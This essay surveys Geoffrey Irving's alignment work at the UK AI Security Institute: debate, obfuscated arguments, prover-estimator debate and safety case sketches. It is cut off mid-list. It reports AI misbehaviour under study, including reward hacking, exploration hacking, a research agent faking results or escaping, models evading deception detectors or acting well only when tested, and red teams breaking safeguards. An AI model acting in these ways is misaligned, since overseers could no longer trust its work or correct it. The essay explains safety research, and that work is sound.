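# Geoffrey Irving's public case for alignment research at the UK AI Security Institute

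## Irving, the institute and the public record

Geoffrey Irving is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans want. From April 2024 until 2026 he worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, first as a Research Director and then as Chief Scientist. Before that he led safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Outside his papers, Irving has explained his work in blog posts, talks and long podcast interviews. He argues there that debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, could help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. He also wants claims of safety to rest on explicit arguments, known as safety cases, and thinks governments should do alignment research and fund others to do it.

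### The institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before release, advises the government on its findings, and funds outside research. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put the institute's technical staff at roughly 100 when he introduced Irving in the episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026). He also noted that AI developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily and that some do not take part.

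In that interview Irving divided AISI's work into catastrophic risks and large-scale effects on society. The catastrophic risks are chemical and biological weapons (in practice, mostly biological), large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. On the societal side, AISI studies persuasion, emotional reliance on AI, attacks on critical national infrastructure and the behaviour of AI agents in the world. Irving spent most of his time on catastrophic risk, while Chris Summerfield, a fellow research director, focused mostly on society.

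Irving explained in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a post on his blog, that the daily work of AISI's researchers depends on how far a risk has already arrived. Developers agree that people might misuse models to make biological weapons, and they have safeguards against it, so AISI can try to break the safeguards. Labenz said in March 2026 that this was getting harder but that AISI's red team, the group that does the attacking, had never failed. For loss of control, no developer had defences to attack when AISI began its research on AI control (ways of containing a model that may be misaligned), so the researchers played both sides, with a blue team simulating the defences and a red team attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind. Irving called alignment "subtler still".

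### Irving's career

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and worked for years on computational physics and geometry, some of it for film studios. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*. In 2015 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where he co-led an effort to train neural networks to prove theorems. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he already knew about AI safety then but saw no good way to work on it, so he chose the related problem of using machine learning to make software verification practical, which would at least make the world a little more secure.

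This period influenced Irving's later work. Theoretical computer science has long been interested in how someone with little computing power can check a computation by someone with far more. Irving said that much of his work since then, including debate, applies that intuition to machine learning. He said this assumes the intuition will hold in some modified form.

At OpenAI he worked with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had already thought a lot about safety, and he led the Reflection Team. His slides for a talk there, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), show it alongside teams named Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. He then moved to DeepMind and led its Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of language models and on longer-term risks from more general AI.

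Irving left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024, after some months of travelling with family and formalising interval arithmetic. By his own estimate, about 80% of his technical advice at first concerned safety cases. Two years later, his narrower focus was alignment, which took 20% of his time, and the rest went to most of the institute's research teams. On 15 May 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. On 10 June, *Sequent* (2026), by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, launched a nonprofit alignment organisation of the same name, with Irving as a co-founder and its chief scientist. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because, as Irving explained on the forum LessWrong, a friend had founded a formal-verification startup called Sequent about a month before.

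### Terms

In his October 2025 keynote at AISI's Alignment Conference, Irving defined *alignment* in a deliberately broad way, as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. If someone asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome and gets a ticket with a fourteen-hour overnight wait in an airport, the assistant has failed in a small way at alignment, because it followed the request literally and didn't do what the person wanted. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of the keynote, written mainly by Edmund Lau, then lists what the definition leaves open, such as which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means. A reader objected in a comment that the definition starts from domination, and that no parent wants a child to obey for life. Irving's keynote doesn't settle that dispute either. He claims only that the tools of many academic fields work however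 one fills in the details.

Irving uses *superintelligence* to mean AI that is more capable than humans across almost all tasks. He insists that its computing power and knowledge would still be limited, even though it would be much faster than people, harder to interpret than present models, and equipped with better heuristics, or rules of thumb, than humans have in many fields. Similarly, a chess engine on a phone beats any grandmaster, yet it examines only a small fraction of the possible games and can lose to a stronger engine. These limits matter a lot for debate, because even a superintelligent debater may fail to find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

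Human ability, meanwhile, stays roughly the same, so at some point people can no longer check an AI system's work directly. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that use AI to help them check it. One such method, debate, works roughly like hiring a second surveyor to review a structural survey. A homeowner who cannot judge the whole report may be able to judge the one page the second surveyor says is wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), a podcast interview, Irving described scalable oversight more loosely, as a model supervising itself as it gets stronger. That description makes the difficulty clearer, because the system doing the checking is also an AI whose honesty nobody has established.

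When asked why supervision should break down once AI passes human level, Irving gave his own example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Suppose a developer trains a program to play the board game Go against one opponent of fixed strength and rewards it for winning. At first, it wins more by playing better. After enough training, it finds moves that work only because this opponent is weak, and it keeps winning while becoming a bad Go player that loses badly to strong opponents. Irving, once a decent amateur, told 80,000 Hours that the same thing happens to him when he plays too many games against much weaker players. If a human judge supplies the reward, the judge is in the position of the weak opponent.

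A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of a new ferry might argue that it can carry 200 passengers across a particular bay in waves of up to two metres, and support each part of that claim with a stability test, a count of lifeboats and the crew's certificates. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which part to dispute, and the argument wouldn't justify taking the ferry out to sea. Irving's early work at AISI was on safety cases for loss of control of AI, with different arguments for models too weak to do severe harm and for models strong enough that misalignment becomes a worry. Safety cases also help to organise research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described how AISI's alignment team breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel,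 with proofs for some and experiments for others.

### The public record

Irving's blog, naml.us, is not the main source for this material. It covers subjects as varied as housing politics in San Francisco, the psychology of typos and the case against ten-thousand-year planning, and in May 2026 only two of its posts were tagged "safety". Besides his farewell to AISI, the relevant post is *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, in which Irving draws a hopeful moral for AI safety from Robert Caro's biography of the American president. Its text gives no date, but the blog lists its newest posts first, and this one appears above a post about Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which came out in English in 2016, so Irving wrote it in that year or later.

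The rest of the record is mostly interviews. Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) dates from his time at OpenAI. AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) is an episode of a technical podcast about alignment research. Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024) is for a general audience and came out after he decided to join AISI but before he started there. After starting, he explained his reasons for joining in an essay on the institute's website, *Why I joined AISI* (2024).

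| Date | Item | Irving's position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 or later | *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, blog post | Private blog | His own words, but an analogy, with one paragraph on AI at the end |
| 6 March 2019 | Future of Life Institute, podcast | OpenAI safety team | An early case for debate |
| 1 July 2022 | AXRP, podcast | DeepMind | Technical: the state of debate, and three language-model projects meant to prepare for it |
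| 25 January 2024 | Clearer Thinking, podcast | About to start at AISI | Useful for what alignment means, less so for technical detail |
| 2024, after the May summit in Seoul | *Why I joined AISI*, essay | AISI | His own words, on his employer's site |
| 28 October 2025 | Keynote, with the write-up *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* | AISI Chief Scientist | His ideas, largely in Lau's wording |
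| 1 March 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution, podcast | AISI Chief Scientist | A long interview in office, with a civil servant's limits |
| 15 May 2026 | *Reflections on AISI*, blog post | Leaving AISI | His own words, looking back |
| 29 June 2026, out on 11 August | 80,000 Hours, podcast | Resolution | The frankest item, and a personal view |

There are also a few minor sources. The public *Safety at OpenAI* slides are only an outline for a discussion. *Asymptotic Safety Guarantees Based On Scalable Oversight* (2025) is a 19-minute podcast episode in which a third party retells another of Irving's talks, so it is poor evidence of what he said. His LessWrong comments are more useful because in them he answers technical objections to debate from people who know the subject.

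The two essays about AISI are the best evidence of how Irving makes the case for government work, but they are also recruitment pieces. He closes the 2024 essay by asking readers to apply, and in 2026 he invites experienced researchers to do his old job. Neither essay is a good source for a full account of the institute's failures. Still, the later post is more self-critical than recruitment required, as he calls his earlier view of independent research "a bad take".

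Irving gave the keynote and drafted the original content, but Lau then did most of the writing, two colleagues contributed and four more reviewed the draft. It is therefore safe to attribute the main ideas to Irving, but not to base an argument on the exact wording. The sources also differ slightly on the date. Lau puts the talk on 28 October, while Irving's invitation, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), gave 29–31 October for the whole event. The keynote may have taken place the evening before, or one of the dates may be wrong. Irving later made a mistake of this kind in a Bluesky post on 13 November, which gave the dates as 29–31 November.

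The two interviews from 2026 need the most care, because Irving's position changed between them. In the first he told Labenz that the things he could say were mostly also what the institute officially thought. He would not discuss exact timelines for advanced AI. When Labenz asked whether the weakness of current safety methods implied at least a 10% chance of disaster, Irving declined to answer, on the ground that a civil servant should not put numbers on such things. (The transcript is machine-made and rough. AISI comes out as "AC", and Irving seems to join both Google Brain and OpenAI in 2015.)

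Four months later, Irving had left AISI and spoke more freely. Tom Reed, who had also once worked at AISI, interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Reed asked about Irving's expectation that full superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, and Irving defended it, while allowing that it could take ten. Asked when would be the right time to slow AI development down, he replied "Now". He was not speaking for AISI. He may well have already held these views in March, since Reed introduced the forecast as something he had said before, but he kept such views out of the March interview. By June he also had a new organisation to explain, based on the premise that the AI companies' own alignment work leaves large gaps.

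## Debate and the problem of hidden flaws

Debate is the oldest idea that Irving defends in public. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, presented it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge without help.

### The debate game

Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each system towards whatever will beat its opponent. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

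In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears a full comparison, which would also cover beaches, the weather in February and the case for Hawaii. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best line of argument, so the result of that one line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice at Go who can't assess a single move can still count the score at the end of a game between experts.

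Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors treated this as an empirical question and tested it only on a toy problem, in which two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised version. Replace the human with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model supplies an answer with evidence and the judge checks it, the judge can settle harder ones (the class NP). Each further turn of argument extends the range, and when the number of turns may itself grow polynomially,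 optimal play lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge sides with her.

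Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is claiming 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, and Bob points to that half. She then has to split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds her false claim is about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the same procedure takes about 330 rounds, even though nobody could list all the primes.

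At every round, though, Bob has to know which half contains the error. With 100-digit numbers, that means knowing the exact count of primes in enormous ranges. The theorem assumes he can compute this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

### Two Lyndon Johnsons

The theorem also assumes that both sides play optimally. In *Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, Irving considers a game in which one player is far better than the rest, and argues that unequal skill in a fair game amounts to unfair rules.

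The clearest case is a Senate vote on raising the minimum wage to a dollar. Johnson, as Majority Leader, had arranged to control the timing of votes. Conservatives opposed the bill, and many liberals thought it covered too few workers. With an hour of discussion left, senators were wandering on and off the floor. Johnson noticed that the strongest opponents on both sides were out of the room, and he called the vote at once.

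In an invented example, the number of supporters on the floor minus the number of opponents averages −4 over the afternoon but varies between −11 and +3. Everyone else plans around the average and expects the bill to fail by about four votes. Johnson watches the count and calls the vote when it reaches +3. To someone who knows only the average and the result, it looks the same as if a rule had given his side seven extra votes.

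Irving finds the same pattern in Johnson's money, speed and secrecy, and one of his examples is directly relevant to debate. In the 1948 Senate race, Johnson's campaign spread the absurd claim that his conservative opponent, Coke Stevenson, was controlled by organised labour. By the time Stevenson issued a clear denial, he couldn't afford to publicise it, while Johnson kept broadcasting the lie. Lying was easier than refuting a lie in that race because Johnson had most of the airtime.

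Unlike senators facing a Johnson, AI developers can choose the rules of the game. Irving proposes matching the agents in ability, resources and speed, and making everything common knowledge so that nobody can tell liberals one thing and conservatives another. Ideally, interpretability methods would also show what each agent is really thinking. In 2026 he put the idea more simply, saying that a second Johnson would expose the first. Such an opponent would also have been counting the senators on the floor and would have kept his allies in their seats.

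Irving also takes comfort that even a contest between unequal opponents pushed Johnson, who in Caro's account cared only about power, towards a housing bill and higher wages. One politician is weak evidence that such contests lead to good outcomes, and Irving himself mentions the Vietnam War. The argument for evenly matched opponents is stronger, but two debaters as skilled as Johnson could still miss the same flaw.

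### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people revealed this problem. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving and Beth Barnes, whom he had hired, ran debates between human experts who stood in for advanced AI. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the design in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the right answer honestly, the other defended a worse answer by any means available, and a judge had at most ten minutes to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

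The debates didn't work at first, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team made debaters break their arguments into short claims and narrow the dispute to one of them. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, so the team added cross-examination. This lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know where the argument went next. With human debaters, the team could only approximate this. Each fix exposed another problem, until the team reached one it could not fix.

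In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this problem the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few flawed steps, and neither side knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater replies that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A liar who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a suitable number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. Quick tests show that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but working out which one would be a step towards factoring RSA-2048, which is extremely hard.

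Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat a careful judge. They worried more about a general recipe that seemed to work on all their physics questions. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the liar has several false subclaims supporting the answer but doesn't know which ones are false.

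Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them flawed, and a judge has time to check only one. A critic who knows the flaw can send the judge straight to it and win every time, while a critic who has to guess wins 1% of the time. The judge also learns little from finding that a step is sound. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one flaw or none, finding one sound step lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to only 49.7%.

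The judge could reject every argument that might hide a flaw, but that would also rule out many true conclusions that need long arguments in which each step matters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters of limited power, people can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. That covers much less than PSPACE, and less than experts know, since an expert's confidence often comes from experience that doesn't translate into steps a layperson could check.

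### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published an attempted repair. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim. In each round the protocol checks Bob's earlier estimate against his estimates for the next layer of subclaims, or, at the last layer, against a human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses if she did not.

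In the 100-step example, Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be sound and that exactly one of them is not, so the conclusion is false. Alice, who doesn't know where the flaw is either, picks a step and says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is sound and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, and Bob never had to find the flaw. (The theorem needs Alice to split her claim into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on Bob's costs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round.)

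For any dishonest strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can ensure that she gains almost nothing by lying, on average. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small chances of error in the subclaims produce only a small chance of error in the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

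If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, overturning that majority takes reversals in 15 of the 60, or a quarter, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of layers. With three layers, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and one in 100 million for ρ = 100. The smaller the guaranteed reward, the more computing power Bob needs to keep a liar's reward below it.

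Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right. Irving and his co-authors chose this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given above.

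Barnes commented under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the forum announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), that the technical work impressed her but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post, where the difficulty had always been to accept the honest arguments as well as reject the dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the question remained open, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets that probe for obfuscation. A month before the announcement, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* had relied on a forthcoming protocol that Irving and his co-authors believed would avoid the problem, provided its stability assumption held.

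A year later Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." This is compatible with the theorem, which shows how to stop a liar from gaining an advantage but not how many true claims have stable arguments. He added that any form of scalable oversight could run into the same obstacle once AI becomes too capable for people to supervise reliably. Experiments with current models can't show whether it will, because the models' adversarial reasoning becomes inaccurate and breaks down after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points.

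### Looking inside the debaters

Bob's guarantee also requires something like a "B knows what A knows" rule. Irving said so in reply to a commenter who asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. He explained that the proof gives both debaters the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would have. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Irving suggested keeping the two similar and also letting Bob attend to Alice's thoughts, or to the context she is working from.

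This is why he pairs debate with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. In the 100-step example, if Alice knows which step is false and Bob can read that from her internal state, he again wins every time. If she doesn't know either, Bob can't learn it from her internal state and has only his probabilities to rely on.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he often guesses an answer by "crazy heuristics" and comes up with the reasons as he talks, and that models do much the same. If so, a judge who hears only the stated reasons may also miss what actually produced the answer.

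White-box methods can also fail under training. At a March meeting summarized in FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind showed how training a model against detectors that look for deception inside it can backfire, and catalogued the ways models evade them. If Bob relies on such a detector in training, he could end up teaching Alice to hide things from it.

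### Biased judges

Debate needs a judge who gets the last small question right, even when the two debaters are honest and perfectly matched. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked Irving to suppose that people always rate gloomy claims as unlikely and cheerful ones as likely. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer every debate towards that bias.

Irving did not claim to have an answer. He thinks of debate as a shortcut through a vast computation in which people judge every part of a question. If their judgements are systematically wrong, the full computation may be unsafe, and even a perfect shortcut won't help. Some protocols might withstand some kinds of error, which Irving had discussed in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, posted in May 2025. His example of a dangerous bias was that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which matters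 if AI systems are going to propose them.

Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, argued at the London workshop that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. He based this on analysis, not an experiment. In the abstract of another talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, he proposed juries as a partial remedy that works if the jurors make different mistakes. If each of three independent jurors is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. But if the debaters find a question on which a common bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single juror and is right only 35% of the time.

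At the same workshop, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind presented a more encouraging result, that debate can reduce reward hacking. The result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), of which Greig is a joint first author. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the model presented solutions to the judge without a critic, it learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for many more training steps. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability of debate training matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has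 peaked and training should stop.

However, the same experiment supports Voudouris's warning. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They could correct the length bias because they had noticed it, but a bias that developers share with the judge would be harder to notice.

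*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate. People chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

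Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of identical AI judges fared worse when they discussed the case. In panels of three, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Mixed panels reversed the pattern, as one would expect from Voudouris's argument.

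Still, 57.6% is only slightly better than chance, and Barnes's team had set its target above 90%. In her 2025 exchange with Irving, Barnes argued for keeping that kind of standard, with well-trained judges who engage deeply, rather than running experiments that look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline. Irving had already complained that most experiments since the 2018 paper were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The judges in Carro's study read three short turns from each side on a question of fact, which leaves little room to hide a flaw that neither debater can find.

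## Safety cases and how hard alignment may be

Even a flawless debate protocol would not show that a particular model is safe to use. Someone would still have to argue that training had worked, that the model would keep behaving as it had in training, and that its remaining mistakes could do little harm. When Irving joined AISI, he set out to learn what such an argument would have to include.

### From misuse to misalignment

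Irving described the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) plan for safety cases in 2024, in *Safety cases at AISI*. Models at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so developers could argue that a model was safe by testing its abilities. That argument fails once a model has those abilities, and nobody knew how to write a full safety case to replace it. AISI therefore planned *sketches*, each a detailed argument for one safety method, with guesses where evidence did not exist yet. Irving wanted the sketches to identify open problems before more capable models arrived, and did not expect any of them to provide high confidence.

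He also pointed out that failing to find a problem is evidence only if the search was good. If a red team fails to break a safeguard in a month, that means little unless the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard. He listed questions on which researchers disagreed widely, including whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures.

Disagreements of this kind help explain why AISI split up the Safety Case Team, which it had started soon after he joined. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that the institute divided it into several teams because oversight changes along a spectrum from risks that are "present today" to those that have yet to appear. When a red team attacks the safeguards against biological misuse, the result is direct evidence of how well they work. For loss of control, people disagree even about whether the threat is plausible and what form it would take.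 Alignment is harder still to test, since a misaligned model that behaves well for now gets the same results as an aligned one, so much of the evidence has to come from theory and from how the developer trained the model.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving wrote with three colleagues in May 2025, was the first detailed sketch for alignment and the first to rest mainly on theory about training. Earlier sketches relied mainly on test results and covered models that were too weak to do harm or were under close control. The paper considers a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. Developers send the agent a question, and it works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second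 copy advises the staff but can't run code. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

| Claim | What it depends on | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can | Exploration guarantees | No robust method exists |
| 2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases | A solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input | Real questions may lack stable arguments, and judges share biases |
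| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Online training | Correction comes after the error |
| 4. Errors at that rate cannot cause a disaster | A low-stakes setting | The most dangerous systems will probably not be in one |

The first claim can fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Suppose a debater could win more debates by pointing out a common flaw in alignment experiments but never does. Training can't reward a move the debater never makes, so its results level off as though it had nothing left to learn. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model has left no such high-reward strategy untried. One idea is to freeze one debater, keep training its opponent, and see whether the frozen debater starts to lose.

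When AISI's team posted the sketch online, a reader objected that a universal guarantee would require getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could check, which is most of the alignment problem. This is a strong objection to relying on such guarantees for every model, but a weaker one for a slightly superhuman agent. The same reader thought developers could handle some cases at some levels of capability.

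The second claim holds only if debate reaches the same answers as the full process of human judgement that it shortens, and that process itself reaches the truth. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. A debater might also define "honest" differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate, the intended protocol, doesn't include it.

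The third claim relies on *online training*, in which developers keep training the agent while they use it. Debate scores every answer and action, and regular retraining corrects the agent if it begins to drift.

The fourth claim needs a low-stakes setting. Suppose, for example, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. If ruining the research takes ten bad actions, the chance of that is about one in nine million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is 63%, and retraining comes too late. The one-in-nine-million figure would be far too low if the agent could coordinate its errors, which is one reason for resetting the data centre.

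Irving and his co-authors did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. They valued the sketch more as a way to find research problems. Pfau, one of the four, hoped the same problems would still matter if someone replaced debate with another form of scalable oversight.

### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers have written safety cases for decades, and some of them think AI researchers use the name without the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a safety case begins with a system's design, follows a list of hazards, and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They compare this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development.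 Testing whether the engine can withstand bird strikes is only one step, and nobody would accept "our test planes haven't crashed" as the whole argument. They add that if AI researchers adopt none of the older methods, the record of safety cases in other industries gives them no reason to use safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues include the debate sketch in their survey and cite it as evidence in an example of their own, but they make no specific objection to it. Their main complaint largely does not apply to it, because most of the sketch's argument concerns how developers train the agent, before and during use, and does not rest on a failure to find faults in a finished product. Some of the boxes where evidence should go are empty, so the sketch could not justify deploying anything, but those boxes are useful to someone looking for research problems.

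Their point about hazards does apply, however. The sketch lists three routes to disaster (false research, malicious code hidden in the results, and the agent's own escape) but works through only the first. If there is a fourth route that nobody has thought of, nobody will pose a research problem about it, and a systematic hazard analysis is a way to look for such routes. The critique also has more force against another use of safety cases that AISI has promoted. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues presented safety cases as a way for developers to implement their safety frameworks. A company that relies on a safety case to release a model needs one that covers the model's whole life.

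### Adversaria and Basinland

The debate sketch cautiously treats every error as if a competent enemy had chosen it. Whether developers need to be this cautious depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Irving described two extreme possibilities in his October 2025 keynote.

He took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist who in 1995 described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which unproved assumptions about computation are true. In Algorithmica, computers can quickly solve any problem whose solution they can quickly check, so cryptography is impossible. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are rare in practice. In Pessiland, they are common, but nobody can use them for cryptography. In Minicrypt, people can keep secrets if they already share a key, and in Cryptomania, even strangers can agree on a key over a public channel. Impagliazzo wanted to clarify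 which open questions separate the worlds, and he did not need to pick a world to do that.

In Irving's *Adversaria*, training produces systems that find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant. A method that closes 99 of 100 gaps fails there because the system finds the last one, and the method may do harm by making people feel safe. Researchers there need defences that hold in the worst case, a much deeper theory of intelligence, and more time. Deployment also has to be restricted and secure.

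In *Basinland*, training has basins of attraction. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour moves further towards it as AI systems help to supervise the training, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Closing 99 gaps may be enough, and several partial methods can add up to a working one. Researchers need to learn what distinguishes good basins from bad ones and steer training into the good ones. They would still need to monitor models, because a model can end up in a bad basin without any hostile intent.

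Irving doesn't claim to know whether we live in Basinland or Adversaria. If a model behaves well in every test, it may have settled in a good basin in Basinland, or recognised that it was being tested in Adversaria. Developers in both worlds would see the same results and might release their models. The release in Basinland would turn out to be safe, but the developer could not have justified it beforehand.

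For this reason Irving favours work that is useful in either world, such as interpretability, and work that helps to tell the worlds apart. He suggested one such project to 80,000 Hours, in which researchers would train a small model along many branching paths, save perhaps 1,000 checkpoints, and map where the paths divide towards good and bad basins. He said this would not give full confidence about superintelligence, but it might show when training is most likely to go wrong.

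### Past human level

Irving expects the hardest test to come when models pass human ability. His argument has four steps:

1. If developers train a model for long enough against a judge of fixed strength, it gets better at satisfying the judge and worse at the real task.
2. While models are weaker than people, people can usually see this happening and correct it. Above human level they increasingly can't.
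3. Nearly all the evidence that models behave well comes from models that are below human level in many ways.
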